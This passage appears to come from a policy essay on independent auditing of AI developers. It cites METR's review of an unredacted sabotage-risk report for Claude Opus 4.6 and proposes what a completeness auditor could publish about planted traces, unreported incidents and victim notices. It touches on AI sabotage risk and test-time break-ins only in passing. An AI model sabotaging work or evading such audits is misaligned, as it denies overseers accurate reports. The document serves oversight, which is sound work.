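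The auditor can do all of this without publishing a transcript. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and discussed the public version's redactions in its review. For the break-ins during tests, Anthropic has agreed to give METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information with METR. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks.

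A completeness auditor could publish the kinds of records it checked, the dates they covered, how many planted traces the developer found, how many incidents the developer had failed to report, and whether every identified victim had confirmed receiving a notice. The developer could ask to remove a trade secret or a victim's name. If the auditor thought a removal changed its conclusions, it should be allowed to say so in the published version.
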